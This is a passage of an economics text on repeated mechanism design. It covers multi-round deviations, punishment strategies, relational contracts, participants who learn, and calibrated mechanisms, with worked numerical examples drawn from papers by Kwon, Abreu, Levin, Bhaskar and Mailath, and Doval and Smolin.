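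Checking breaches one at a time can give the wrong answer when a breach changes what the participant wants to do next. Suppose a firm pays a trainee 1 a week for two weeks, plus a bonus of 1.5 if she passes a test at the end. She passes only if she studies in both weeks, and studying costs her 1 a week. Ignoring discounting, she ends up with 1.5 if she studies in both weeks, 1 if she skips one and 2 if she skips both. A reviewer who checks each week separately, assuming she studies in the other, finds no gain from skipping and wrongly approves the scheme. But once the trainee has skipped the first week, she has lost the bonus, so she gains by skipping the second week too. Skipping both is a double deviation, meaning a pair of breaches that is profitable only when combined.

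Kwon (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard*, shows why this problem is common where participants have private information or take actions that the designer cannot see. After a breach, the designer doesn't know which situation the participant is in or what the participant would do there. It is much easier to check only whether a participant gains by breaking the rule once and then doing whatever the designer expects. Kwon's calculations for two breaches in a row show that this check can miss a profitable plan, because the first breach changes what the second is worth.

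Kwon then proves that the easy check is enough in two kinds of environment. In one, participants see everything relevant about their current state in each round, and earlier actions affect later results only through that state. The mechanism asks participants for their state and bases its recommendation on the answer. The trainee would report in the second week that she had skipped the first, and the firm would tell her not to study. Skipping both weeks then counts as one breach followed by honesty and obedience, so the easy check detects it.

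The other environment covers participants who never see the state, such as workers who don't know how promising their project is. It requires that participants can deviate only downwards, for instance by working less than the designer recommends, and that effort is more valuable when the project is good. A worker who slacks and gets poor results blames the slacking, so she stays more optimistic about the project than her employer is. Her optimism makes slacking again no more tempting than slacking the first time. If neither set of conditions holds, the designer has to consider longer plans for deviating, and Kwon gives a single inequality that covers them all.

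### Two limits on exclusion

Exclusion lowers a participant's payoff in each later round by at most the difference between what it gets from taking part and its outside option. If B could get 0.29 elsewhere, a planner who notices every breach would need B's δ to be at least 0.91, and if B could get 0.30, no δ would be high enough. Better monitoring doesn't help with this, but paying B more does, because it reduces the gain from disobeying and increases the loss from exclusion. If the planner gives B an extra 0.05 a round and the outside option is 0.20, the gain falls to 0.05 and the loss per later round rises to 0.15, so the threshold for δ drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

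The other limit arises when everyone knows when the arrangement will end. Suppose it ends after round 10, and the planner threatens to stop making recommendations, which would lead the users to crowd onto channel 1 again. In round 10 the users have no later rounds to lose, so B and C both choose channel 1. A expects this and won't pay 0.6 for a channel that it will have to share. All three users therefore crowd onto channel 1 in round 10, whatever they did before.

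The threat of crowding in round 10 deters no one in round 9, because the crowd will form anyway. B and C therefore disobey in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The arrangement fails from the first round, even if the users are very patient.

The collapse is only partial if the planner can exclude B and the outside option is 0.20, because even the crowd is then worth 0.067 more per round to B than exclusion. With δ = 0.9, losing that difference in round 10 is worth 0.06 to B in round 9, which is less than the 0.10 it gains by disobeying. In round 8, B would lose the difference in two later rounds, worth 0.114 in total, so it obeys. The planner therefore loses B's obedience only in the last two rounds.

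Leaving the end date open avoids the problem because participants have no final round to reason back from. The chance of stopping remains, but its only effect is to lower δ. If the end date has to be public, the planner can hold a deposit until after the last round.

### Permanent, temporary and harshest punishments

Game theorists call a strategy that punishes a single breach forever a *grim trigger*. In the simplest version, everybody returns for good to a one-shot equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone if there were only one round. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general result that, if all the participants are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome they all prefer to that equilibrium. The crowd on channel 1 is such an equilibrium, so the threat to return to it is credible.

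A punishment that ends after *K* rounds is milder, and the condition becomes

$$g \le q\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^K)\,L .$$

If δ = 0.9 and the planner notices every breach, two rounds of exclusion are enough to deter a B whose outside option is 0.20, and three are enough if the outside option is 0.25. If the planner instead threatens to stop making recommendations, four rounds of the resulting crowding are enough. Permanent punishment is therefore more than is needed to deter a patient participant, and it causes large losses if the designer sometimes punishes by mistake. For any δ below 1, a single round of exclusion would not deter a B whose outside option is 0.20, because the 0.10 it loses tomorrow is worth less to it than the 0.10 it gains today.

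A short punishment can still work if it is worse than exclusion. Suppose the planner readmits B only after B spends one unpaid round measuring channels, when B could have earned 0.20 elsewhere. With δ = 0.9, obeying forever is worth 3.0. Disobeying once and then doing the unpaid round is worth 0.40 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.83, so B obeys.

B must also be willing to accept the penalty. In the unpaid round, B could refuse, take the 0.20 and face the same demand in the next round. Refusing once is worth 0.20 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.63, and accepting is worth 2.7. B accepts because the planner restarts the punishment after a refusal and treats B well once it ends. If δ were below 2/3, B would rather stay away for good.

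*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that this pattern is general. In repeated games with discounting, each player has a worst equilibrium, which is the harshest punishment that everyone, including the punished player, would go along with. Any outcome that credible threats can support can be supported by a simple set of threats. After any breach by a player, everyone switches to that player's worst equilibrium, and if the player breaks the rules of the punishment, it starts again. Three users therefore need only four plans, the normal one and one punishment for each user. The punishment depends only on who broke the rule, so it doesn't need to match the offence.

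B can always guarantee itself 0.267 a round by going to channel 1, since at most two others can share it. Crowding onto channel 1 gives B exactly that, so the other users cannot punish B more harshly through their choice of channel. If they can neither exclude B nor take money from it, no threat will make B accept 0.30 on channel 2 when B's δ is below 0.75. The planner would have to find another instrument or offer B better terms.

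### Punishments that hurt the punisher

The planner also loses by punishing B permanently. It earns 0.4 a round while the users obey and nothing once they crowd onto channel 1, whereas the breach earned B 0.10 once. The planner, B and C would all be better off if they agreed to forget the breach and start again, and if B expects this, the threat doesn't deter it. Excluding B is less wasteful, because A and C can continue on channels 1 and 2, but one of the channels worth 0.2 goes unused and the total yield falls from 1.3 to 1.1. A planner can make its threats more believable by building them into software that it cannot easily override, or by treating many users the same way, so that forgiving one would encourage the others to break the rules.

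Abreu's result covers games in which players move simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that the result can fail when some players move after others and could respond to a breach immediately. Responding immediately may lower a player's own payoff, so that player needs a reward for doing it.

Their first example is a game between two firms that can be read as market entry. In the first round, an entrant can stay out, which gives it 0 and the incumbent 11, or enter on a large scale, which gives both firms 3. If it enters on a small scale, the incumbent can tolerate this, which gives both firms 6, or fight, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 5. In the second round, both firms get the same payoff of 6, 4 or 2, depending on how well they coordinate.

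The incumbent wants the entrant to stay out. Second-round penalties alone cannot deter small-scale entry, because the entrant gains 6 from it if the incumbent tolerates it and loses only 4 if its second-round payoff drops from 6 to 2. The incumbent therefore has to fight, although fighting immediately lowers its payoff by 1. It will fight if each firm gets 4 in the second round when it does and only 2 when it doesn't. The entrant then gets 1 + 4 = 5 from small-scale entry, compared with 0 + 6 = 6 from staying out.

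The same second-round payoff of 4 would be too high after large-scale entry, since the entrant would get 3 + 4 = 7. Large-scale entry has to lead to a second-round payoff of 2 each. The firms therefore need different punishments for different breaches by the same player. This is difficult because their interests coincide in the second round, so rewarding the incumbent for fighting also rewards the entrant.

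Mailath and colleagues find a different problem when two players have to punish together, for instance when two customers must both refuse an offer for it to fail. The players may not both be able to get the largest reward, so the larger share should go to whichever of them gave up more by refusing, and who that is again depends on the breach. These complications matter only for fairly impatient players. If δ is close to 1, small differences in later payoffs outweigh any immediate loss from punishing.

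### When the designer's promises are in doubt

Rewards raise the same question of credibility as punishments. The planner might promise B and C a bonus at the end of each round if they obey, and then keep the money. Jonathan Levin's theory of relational contracts (2003) covers such agreements, which no court enforces and the parties keep only because they value the relationship more than a one-off gain from cheating.

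An employer who owes a bonus *b* pays it only if *b* is at most δ/(1 − δ) times what the employer gains per round from continuing the relationship. Similarly, a worker who owes a penalty *f* pays it only if *f* is at most δ/(1 − δ) times what the worker gains per round. Adding the two conditions gives Levin's enforcement constraint:

$$b + f \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(S - \bar S).$$

Here *S* is what both parties together earn per round, and *S̄* is what they would earn together if they parted. The left side is the difference between the best and worst payments the worker can receive for its performance. This difference can't exceed the discounted future value of the relationship. How the parties divide that value doesn't affect the limit, because they can use a fixed payment at the start of each round to shift value between them.

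In the channel example, B and C each get 0.20 from the channel if they obey and 0.40 if they disobey. If the planner pays each of them a bonus of 0.20 after they obey, obedience is as good as disobedience even for a user with δ = 0, and a slightly larger bonus makes it strictly better. The planner's patience now matters instead of the users'. Each round, the planner collects 0.6 from A, pays out 0.4 and keeps 0.2. If it withholds the bonuses, it saves 0.4 today but loses 0.2 in every later round because the users stop trusting it. The promise is therefore credible only if the planner's δ is at least 2/3.

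The planner can do better by charging B and C a fee of 0.133 each at the start of every round and still paying the bonus at the end. Each of them then earns 0.267, the same as in the crowd, and the planner keeps 0.467 a round. It now has more to lose by cheating, so it will pay the bonuses if its δ is at least 0.46. This requires the users to see when the planner cheats any one of them, and to accept an arrangement that is no better for them than the crowd. If everyone has the same δ and it is below 0.46, no combination of fees and bonuses works, because payments must differ by 0.40 in total between obedience and disobedience and the arrangement produces only 0.467 a round more than the crowd.

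## Redoing the sum as the participant learns its own payoffs

The thresholds for B assume that its estimates never change. But B uses channel 2 whenever it obeys, and each success or failure there changes its running average. That average affects both what B gains now by disobeying and what it loses later.

### Good and bad news about the recommended channel

Suppose B's estimate of 0.20 for channel 2 comes from 3 successes in 15 tries. Five failures in a row would lower it to 3 in 20, or 0.15. A channel that works a fifth of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. The planner still pays B 0.10, so obeying is now worth 0.25 a round instead of 0.30. B's gain from joining A on channel 1 rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and its loss from exclusion, with an outside option of 0.20, falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the planner notices every breach, the δ needed to deter B rises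 from 0.5 to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. A user with δ = 0.6 would obey before the failures but not after them.

| B's estimate of channel 2 | Payoff from obeying | Gain today from disobeying | Loss per later round | Smallest δ that deters B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | any |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
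| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | none |

The threshold moves quickly because any drop in B's payoff from obeying adds the same amount to its gain from disobeying. That gain and the loss from exclusion always add up to 0.20, the difference between the 0.40 that B can grab once and its outside option, so each 0.01 drop in the estimate raises the threshold by 0.05. At an estimate of 0.10, obeying is worth no more than leaving, so exclusion doesn't deter B however patient it is.

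The threat to return to crowding fails sooner. The crowd is worth 0.267 a round to B, so once B's estimate of channel 2 falls below 0.167, it would rather be in the crowd than obey.

Most of this danger comes early. A user with δ = 0.6 obeys as long as its estimate is at least 0.18. If the estimate comes from 3 successes in 15 tries, two more failures take it below 0.18. If it comes from 20 in 100, that takes twelve failures in a row. A planner could keep the user obeying in the early rounds by paying more, since an extra 0.05 exactly offsets a fall in the estimate from 0.20 to 0.15. But if the planner knows B's results only from B's reports, paying more after bad news gives B a reason to report failures that didn't happen.

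The table treats each new estimate as final, although B knows that more news will come. Suppose B will find out tomorrow whether channel 2 is worth 0.35 or 0.05, each equally likely, so the average is still 0.20. If the news is good, obeying will pay 0.45 a round, more than B could get by disobeying. If it is bad, B will break the rule, taking 0.40 once on channel 1, and then leave. B must still be in good standing to have these choices tomorrow, so the prospect of news lowers the δ needed to keep it obedient today from 0.5 to about 0.34.

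### What B learns by disobeying

While B obeys, it learns only about its own channel, so its estimate of 0.8 for channel 1 has not changed since it last used that channel. If that estimate is too high, B overestimates what it would gain by disobeying, and it can find this out only by disobeying.

The chance to learn gives B a further reason to disobey, and sometimes the only one. B values channel 4 at 0.05. Suppose this is because B thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the channel always works and that otherwise it never does. One try would show which is true, but B would give up 0.30 today for an expected 0.05, a loss of 0.25. If the channel worked, B could earn 1 instead of 0.30 in every later round, so the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 per later round. With no punishment, B would try the channel if its δ were above about 0.88, so a patient user would disobey even though the immediate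 condition for incentive compatibility holds.

To include this in the deterrence condition, let *v* be the expected gain per later round from what a participant learns by breaking the rule. Suppose it can use the knowledge only if it escapes exclusion, and can then use it without breaking the rule again, for instance by asking for a different channel. It has no reason to break the rule if

$$g \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\bigl[\,qL-(1-q)\,v\,\bigr].$$

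With *g* = *L* = 0.10 and a planner who notices half of all breaches, the threshold for δ is 0.67 if there is nothing to learn and 0.71 if *v* = 0.02. If *v* is 0.10 or more, no δ is high enough. If exclusion cuts a user off from the channels, what the user has learned becomes useless, so a planner who notices every breach can ignore *v*. If exclusion only stops the planner's recommendations, the user still benefits from what it has learned.

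### When a hidden breach makes beliefs part

A breach that the designer misses also changes what the designer believes. In a model by Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, a firm has introduced new equipment, and neither the employer nor the worker knows whether the job is now easy or hard. The employer sees output but not effort. In one of their numerical examples, a hard-working employee produces good output with probability 3/4 if the job is easy and 1/2 if it is hard. For one who shirks, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose both sides start by thinking an easy job as likely as a hard one. If the worker shirks while the employer assumes that she worked, Bayes' rule gives them different beliefs whatever happens:

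| Output | Employer's probability that the job is easy | Shirker's probability that the job is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Poor | 0.33 | 0.40 |

After poor output, the employer blames the job, but the worker knows that her shirking was partly responsible. After good output, she is more impressed with the job than the employer is, because she knows the output came without effort. She is more optimistic than the employer by 0.067 in both cases.

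Kwon has a convenient way to put a price on this gap. Instead of one continuation value, the designer calculates two, one for an easy job and one for a hard job, both for a worker who does what the employer expects from now on. A worker's actual continuation value is the average of the two, weighted by her own beliefs. A worker who has shirked faces the same two values with different weights, so she expects more than the employer thinks by

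$$\text{gap in beliefs} \times (\text{value if the job is easy} - \text{value if it is hard}).$$

Economists call such a gain an information rent, a payoff participants earn because they know something the designer doesn't. This method avoids tracking a shirker's beliefs through every later round.

The usual shortcut is to check only whether a participant gains by breaking the rule once and then doing what the designer expects. Private beliefs can make this check insufficient, but Kwon gives two sets of conditions, described earlier, under which it is enough. In the first, participants see everything relevant about their situation in each round, so past breaches don't affect their beliefs. In the second, nobody sees the situation and participants have no private evidence about it. In this second case, breaches must also go in only one direction, such as working less, and leave the participant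 more optimistic than the designer. Effort must be worth at least as much in good situations as in bad ones, which the designer can often check only after working out the mechanism. Bhaskar and Mailath's numerical example meets the second set of conditions. Effort raises the chance of good output by 1/4 in both kinds of job, so a shirker's extra optimism doesn't make shirking again any more tempting.

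User B fails that requirement because only B sees its successes and failures. It doesn't fit Kwon's other environment either, since it never sees a channel's true quality. A secret visit to channel 1 can make B more or less optimistic. If B wins the draw there and the channel works, its estimate rises from 8 in 10 to 9 in 11, its temptation rises from 0.10 to 0.109, and the planner's estimate is out of date. The planner therefore has to consider plans in which B secretly explores, then misreports, and perhaps then disobeys openly. The problem disappears if the planner can see which channel B uses and whether each message gets through, because both then have the same evidence.

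Kwon also shows that if participants receive no private evidence, the designer gains nothing by asking what they believe. The rule only has to make obedience the best choice for participants who have obeyed so far, and the designer already knows what they believe. This holds even though a participant who had secretly broken the rule could have beliefs the designer doesn't know. Since B does receive private evidence, the planner needs its reports.

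### Why a longer future can make shirking more tempting

Bhaskar and Mailath consider an employer who can't commit to future pay. Each period, the employer offers a contract just good enough for a worker who shares its beliefs to accept. A worker who has shirked is more optimistic than the employer, so the next contract is worth more to her than the minimum she would accept. This is a form of the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results would lead the employer to expect more of them.

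Suppose effort lowers the worker's utility by 1 per period. In the last period, working raises her chance of good output by 1/4, so good output has to bring her 4 more in utility than poor output. An easy job also raises that chance by 1/4, so it is worth 1 more to her than a hard one. Shirking in the second-to-last period makes her more optimistic by 0.067, which gains her 0.067 later. To deter her, the employer has to make up for this gain as well as for her effort, so the reward for good output in that period rises to 4 × 1.067 = 4.27.

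With *T* periods, shirking in the first period brings a later gain of (*T* − 1)/15, which is 0.133 for three periods. With 16 periods, this gain equals the cost of effort, so the reward for good output has to be 8, twice what a single period would require.

Bhaskar and Mailath prove that the later gain from shirking grows at least in proportion to the time remaining, even though the worker and the employer both keep learning and their beliefs about the job converge. They show in a similar example that the gain would stay bounded if the reward for good output stayed at its one-period level. But the reward in each period has to offset the gains from all the periods after it, and a higher reward makes every remaining difference in beliefs worth more. Their proof of this growth requires that an easier job affects output in the same way as more effort, which is always true if there are only two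 levels of output and both an easier job and more effort make good output more likely.

With discounting, the gain still grows with the length of the relationship, but only up to a limit. The discounted sum 1 + δ + δ² + … replaces the number of periods, so in the example the gain approaches 0.6 over a long relationship if δ = 0.9, and 6.6 if δ = 0.99. In the simple deterrence condition, patience helps the designer because it makes lost rewards count for more. Here the worker has no such rewards to lose, since she never earns more than her outside option by obeying, so patience only increases the value of misleading the employer.

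Rewards that depend so heavily on output expose the worker to risk, and a risk-averse worker has to be paid to bear it. The expected wage needed to induce effort grows at least linearly with the time remaining, and exponentially if the worker's utility is the logarithm of her pay. If the relationship is long enough, demanding effort in every period can't be optimal for the employer.

It is harder to say when the employer should demand effort. In a version with a new employer in every period, Bhaskar and Mailath calculate that a first employer who thinks the job is easy with probability 0.65 should induce effort if the relationship lasts 1, 2 or 4 periods, but not if it lasts 3 or 5. The worker profits from a difference between her beliefs and her employer's only in periods when the employer wants effort, so inducing effort now costs less when later employers won't want it.

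The result also depends on the worker's outside option. If other employers pay more to someone who seems good at the job, shirking damages her reputation with them. In the example, this damage cancels the gain when the outside option is worth 1 more per period to a worker known to be good than to one known to be bad, which is the same as the cost of effort. If the difference is larger, concern for her reputation makes her work harder, as in Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns.

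### Fixing the terms in advance

The worker gains from the employer's pessimism because the employer acts on it when setting her pay. An employer who fixes all future terms at the start takes this gain away, and Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, show how much difference that makes. In their model, an agent works on a project that may be good or bad. Success is possible only if the project is good and the agent works, so every failure lowers the belief that the project is good. If that belief starts at β₀ and a working agent succeeds on a good project with probability λ per period, the belief at the start of period *t* is

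$$\beta_t=\frac{\beta_0(1-\lambda)^{t-1}}{\beta_0(1-\lambda)^{t-1}+(1-\beta_0)}.$$

The agent should keep working as long as β_t λ, its chance of success in that period, is at least the cost of effort divided by the value of success. If β₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.5, success is worth 1 and effort costs 0.1, the chances of success in the first four periods are 0.25, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.06, so the agent should give up after three failures. A more able agent doesn't always continue for longer, because it learns more from each failure. The agent should stop after two failures if λ = 0.3, and after one if λ = 0.9.

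In this model, an agent who secretly shirks learns nothing from the failure that follows, so its belief stays at 0.5 while the employer's falls to 0.33. Hidden effort still doesn't reduce the employer's profit if the employer knows the agent's ability, because the employer can sell the project to the agent for a fixed price at the start and pay 1 for a success whenever it comes. The agent then receives the whole benefit of its effort and stops at the right time. The agent is also risk-neutral and can pay up front, so this model differs from Bhaskar and Mailath's in more than commitment.

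Efficiency is lost when the employer knows neither the agent's effort nor the agent's ability. Halac and colleagues prove that the best menu of contracts makes the more able agent work for the efficient length of time and usually makes the less able one stop too early. The shorter contract gives a more able agent less reason to pretend to be less able.

Their solution can take the form of an advance with penalties, like a publisher's advance that the author must repay if the book doesn't arrive. For a less able agent with the numbers above, a three-period contract and δ = 0.9, the penalties for failure are 0.04, 0.06 and 1.00. The last has to be that large because the agent by then has only a 10 per cent chance of success, and a smaller penalty would not justify effort costing 0.1. The two small penalties stop the agent from putting work off. They rise because the agent grows more pessimistic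 with each failure and so needs a stronger reason to work. As before, the calculation must account for hidden beliefs, since an agent who shirks in the second period enters the third with a belief of 0.33 instead of 0.20 and a better chance of success.

An employer can also limit the gain from shirking by ending the relationship sooner. In *Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts*, DeMarzo and Sannikov (2017) study a firm that its owners can close, where both the owners and the manager learn from output how profitable the firm will be. As in Bhaskar and Mailath's model, shirking makes the owners too pessimistic, and the manager can earn a rent from the difference in beliefs. The optimal contract reduces this rent by closing some firms that are worth continuing. In a young firm, poor results permanently raise the level of profitability below which the firm closes,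 so a manager who has shirked gains less from having misled the owners. When profitability reflects only the manager's own private ability, such closures are unnecessary, and a simple share in the firm is optimal.

### When participants explore for their own sake

The curiosity that tempts B to break a rule can also save the designer money. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that wants to know which product is best on average for a group of users. The users have different tastes, each is learning what it likes, and the company sees what they choose and how well it suits them. A user that cares only about the current round keeps choosing whatever has worked best so far, so the company has to pay for each trial of anything else. A far-sighted user tries other products unpaid, because one of them might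 turn out better. Lai and Robbins showed that any learning strategy that does well in all environments must try each inferior option a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Free trials alone aren't enough to find the product that is best on average. Shi and colleagues simulated two users and three products over 100,000 rounds. The products were worth 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01 to one user and 0.01, 0.47 and 0.89 to the other, so the second had the highest average, 0.47 against 0.45. Each user soon settled on its own favourite, and a company that only watched picked the second product 53 per cent of the time. If each trial is a simple success or failure, Lai and Robbins's lower bound requires each user to try the second product only about 20 times, but telling averages of 0.47 and 0.45 apart reliably takes about 2,000 trials.

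The company in Shi and colleagues' mechanism therefore only observes users in the first half of the rounds and offers bonuses in the second half. In each round of the second half, it finds the remaining product whose average is least certain and offers a bonus to the user who has tried that product least. It never offers another bonus to a user who refuses one. In the simulation, this mechanism always identified the best product.

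The bonus is 1, the highest payoff that any product can give, so no user does better in that round by refusing it. The ban deals with users who might hold out for better offers. To prove that refusing never benefits a user, Shi and colleagues compare any user who refuses with an imitator who accepts every bonus, ignores what it learns in those rounds, and otherwise behaves like the refuser. The imitator has the same sequence of ordinary rounds, except that rounds worth at least 1 replace some at the end. No ordinary round is worth more than 1, so the imitator does at least as well. The proof adds up payoffs without discounting, but the same comparison works for any δ. To make the result independent of users' patience, the designer pays much more than the 0.10 that B receives.

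With *M* users, *K* products, *T* rounds and a permitted error probability ε, the expected total of the bonuses is at most of the order

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\left[\frac{\log(KT/\varepsilon)}{M\Delta_k^2}+\frac{\log\log(KT/\varepsilon)}{\Delta_k^2}-F_{k,m}\right]^{+},$$

where Δ_*k* is the amount by which product *k* falls short of the best average (for the best product itself, its lead over the runner-up), and the plus sign means that negative terms count as zero. The first two terms give the number of trials needed from each user. *F* is the number that user *m* makes for free in the first half, which grows with log *T* and is larger for products that the user finds close to its favourite. If the users follow UCB, a standard rule that picks the option with the highest average plus an allowance for uncertainty, a similar bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4*MK*/*T* and not just on average.

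Shi and colleagues conclude that exploration becomes almost free with enough users. But only the first term of the formula shrinks as users join, so the company also needs enough rounds for the free trials to outgrow the second term. The constants are also large enough that, in the two-user example, the guarantee would require about 800,000 trials of each product per user, eight times the length of the simulation. The simulations are more encouraging. With 30 products and gaps of about 0.005 between the best two, the bonuses shrank as the number of users rose and disappeared above 120 users.

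The bounds also assume that users explore in the first half as they would if no bonuses were coming. If a far-sighted user works out that the money goes to whoever has tried a product least, they have a reason to avoid that product until the company pays. The proof that users accept every bonus doesn't rule out this behavior.

The designer's task is harder if it can't see the participants' results. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives the example of a power company that pays a firm to reserve battery storage for the grid. The power company sees how much storage the firm reserves but not what the firm earns from it, which the firm is still learning. The power company's only evidence of those earnings is how the firm's choices respond to the payments on offer.

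The planner estimates a user's values from its choices under different payments. Suppose a user prefers channel 2 to channel 3 when the planner offers 0.10 extra for channel 3, but switches when the planner offers 0.15. Channel 2 is then worth between 0.10 and 0.15 more to the user than channel 3. The planner can learn only such differences, since adding the same amount to every channel's value would change none of the choices. A learning user also makes mistakes, so its choices may contradict each other. Dogan and colleagues therefore pick the values under which the user would have given up the least in total through its past choices. The planner sometimes sets payments at random to gather evidence, and otherwise uses its current estimates to steer the user.

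They prove that these estimates converge to the true differences and that the planner's regret, compared with a planner who knows all the average payoffs, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof works for any learning rule if the user's probability of a mistaken choice in round *t* falls roughly as fast as 1/√*t*. Learning may be slow if there are many options. The proof relies on a minimum probability that a random set of payments exposes a wrong estimate, and this minimum falls by more than half with each option added.

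Their user takes each round's payments as given and doesn't try to influence later ones. A user who understood the method could turn down small payments to make the recommended channel look worse than it is, just as Amin and colleagues' patient buyer refuses good prices to get better ones later.

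## Checking what participants can work out about the mechanism

Returning participants learn what their own options are worth, and they also learn how the mechanism works because they see what the designer does in every round. This can undermine a rule that relies on information only the designer has, such as a seller's knowledge of demand or a planner's record of every user's results.

### A rule that works only once

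Doval and Smolin's seller, described earlier, gives a good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. Low and high demand are equally likely. Demand never changes, so a buyer comes back only if she got the good for free. The table shows what each buyer expects before her first purchase.

| Buyer's value | Chance of high demand, in her view | Price she expects in the first round | Gain she expects in the first round | Gain she expects in each later round |
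|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The later gains are the buyer's value times the chance that the good is free.

In a single round, the seller earns 0.75 on average, the good's full value to the buyer. In later rounds it earns nothing, because the buyers who return pay nothing. A seller who openly charged 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high would earn 1/2 from low demand, because everyone buys, and 2/3 from high demand, because two buyers in three have a value of 1. That averages 0.583 in every round, since a buyer who knows the demand has no more reason to leave than one who doesn't. Charging the same price regardless of demand would earn at most 0.5. The seller can therefore profit from its information in the long run, but only by using it openly.

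### Testing a rule against what it reveals

Doval and Smolin turn this reasoning into a general test. For each situation that the designer might know about, the reviewer writes down a participant's *menu*, which lists what she would get, and with what probability, for each report she could make. Someone who used the mechanism for long enough, and tried different reports, would learn her menu. The mechanism is *calibrated* if honesty and taking part are still best for her once she knows it. For a participant with private information θ and a menu *s*, the conditions are

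$$E[u(s(\theta),\theta)\mid\theta,s]\ \ge\ E[u(s(\theta'),\theta)\mid\theta,s]\ \text{ for every false report }\theta',$$

and the left side must also be at least the value of her outside option. They must hold for every kind of participant and for every menu that could arise. If two situations produce the same menu, she cannot tell them apart, and the conditions have to hold only on average over the two.

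The seller's original rule fails this test. When demand is high, the buyer gets the good and pays 3/2 whatever they report, and a buyer who knows this would rather leave. The open prices of 1/2 and 1 pass the test.

A rule that stays the same in every round and passes the test is safe however patient the participants are. If honesty is best on each possible menu, it is also best for someone who doesn't yet know which menu she faces, and she gains nothing by experimenting to find out. A rule that fails may still work on impatient participants if they expect to lose more by experimenting than they would gain from it.

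With several participants, each one's menu depends on what the others report, and the test assumes that the others report honestly. Each participant learns only how her own reports affect her own outcomes, so she may never find out how the rule treats everyone else.

### When concealment helps and when it does not

Doval and Smolin prove that a designer who has to pass this test gains nothing from concealment if participants have *private values*. With private values, the designer's information doesn't affect what an outcome is worth to a participant, although it may indicate how many participants have high values. The designer then does best by using the rule that would be optimal in each situation if everyone knew the situation. Concealment normally helps because a good deal in one situation can make up for a bad deal in another. But a participant with private values who knows her menu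 doesn't care which situation produced it, so each menu has to be acceptable by itself. The theorem covers several participants if each cares only about her own outcome and their values are independent of one another once the situation is known.

Concealment can help when the designer knows something that affects how much participants want the good. In another of Doval and Smolin's examples, a seller knows whether its good is of kind L or kind R, which are equally likely. There are three equally common types of buyer:

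| Kind of good | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Value to type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If buyers know whether a good is L or R, the seller's best price is 2 either way. Two of the three types buy, and the seller earns 1.33 on average. If the seller reveals nothing and charges everyone 1.5, all three types buy and it earns 1.5. It earns more by revealing the kind of half the L goods, pricing those at 2 and all other goods at 5/3. A buyer who sees the price of 5/3 infers that the good is R with probability 2/3. The good is then worth 2 to type 2 and 5/3 to types 1 and 3, so everyone buys, and the seller's average rises to 1.58. A mechanism that buyers faced only once could earn 1.67.

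The seller first discloses something about the situation, then applies a rule that depends only on the buyer's report. Doval and Smolin prove that, with a single participant, two-step methods like this can achieve exactly the same outcomes as calibrated mechanisms. This makes the best calibrated mechanism much easier to find, because the designer can work out the best rule for each belief the participant might hold and then choose which beliefs to induce, provided they average out to the initial belief. The designer never needs to induce more beliefs than there are situations. With several participants, every calibrated mechanism corresponds to a similar method with private disclosures, but some such methods are not calibrated.

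Partial concealment works in the example because the ranking of buyers by value reverses with the kind of good. Type 3 wants L the most and R the least, so uncertainty about the kind makes the buyers' values more alike, and one price can capture more of that value. When the same buyers always want the good most, Doval and Smolin show that a seller whose rule involves no lotteries gains nothing by concealing what it knows. Similarly, they find that in a standard class of advertising auctions, a platform loses nothing by telling advertisers, before they bid, how often people click on their advertisements.

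These results assume that participants learn from what they receive and pay, but not from how much they enjoy it. This is a serious limitation when participants learn from experience. A type 3 buyer who paid 5/3 for an R good would notice that it was worth only 1 to her and stop buying, and a type 1 buyer would do the same with an L good. The price of 5/3 would then attract two types in three and earn 1.11, less than the 1.33 from revealing everything. Similarly, user B finds out whether a channel works each time it uses one, so the planner can't expect to hide a channel's quality for long from the users it sends there.

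### What repetition and memory add

The test applies to a single round, but Doval and Smolin also derive it from repeated play. In their model, one participant uses the same mechanism forever, her private information changes at random from round to round, and the designer's information stays fixed. She cares only about her long-run average payoff, which no finite number of experiments can change. They prove that the outcomes a designer can achieve in the long run are exactly those of the two-step methods in which honesty and participation are best. They do not extend this result to several participants, who could also learn from one another's experiments.

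A designer could instead keep records and make today's outcome depend on everything the participant has done before, which makes some lies unprofitable. The priority lane described earlier is worth 1 to a driver on ordinary days and 5 on urgent days. Suppose half of her days are urgent and the operator lets her use the lane whenever she reports an urgent trip. If the operator knows how often her trips are urgent, it can compare her reports with that frequency over a long period and punish her if they differ. To escape detection, she has to report an urgent trip as ordinary for every ordinary trip she reports as urgent, so she loses 5 for every 1 she gains.

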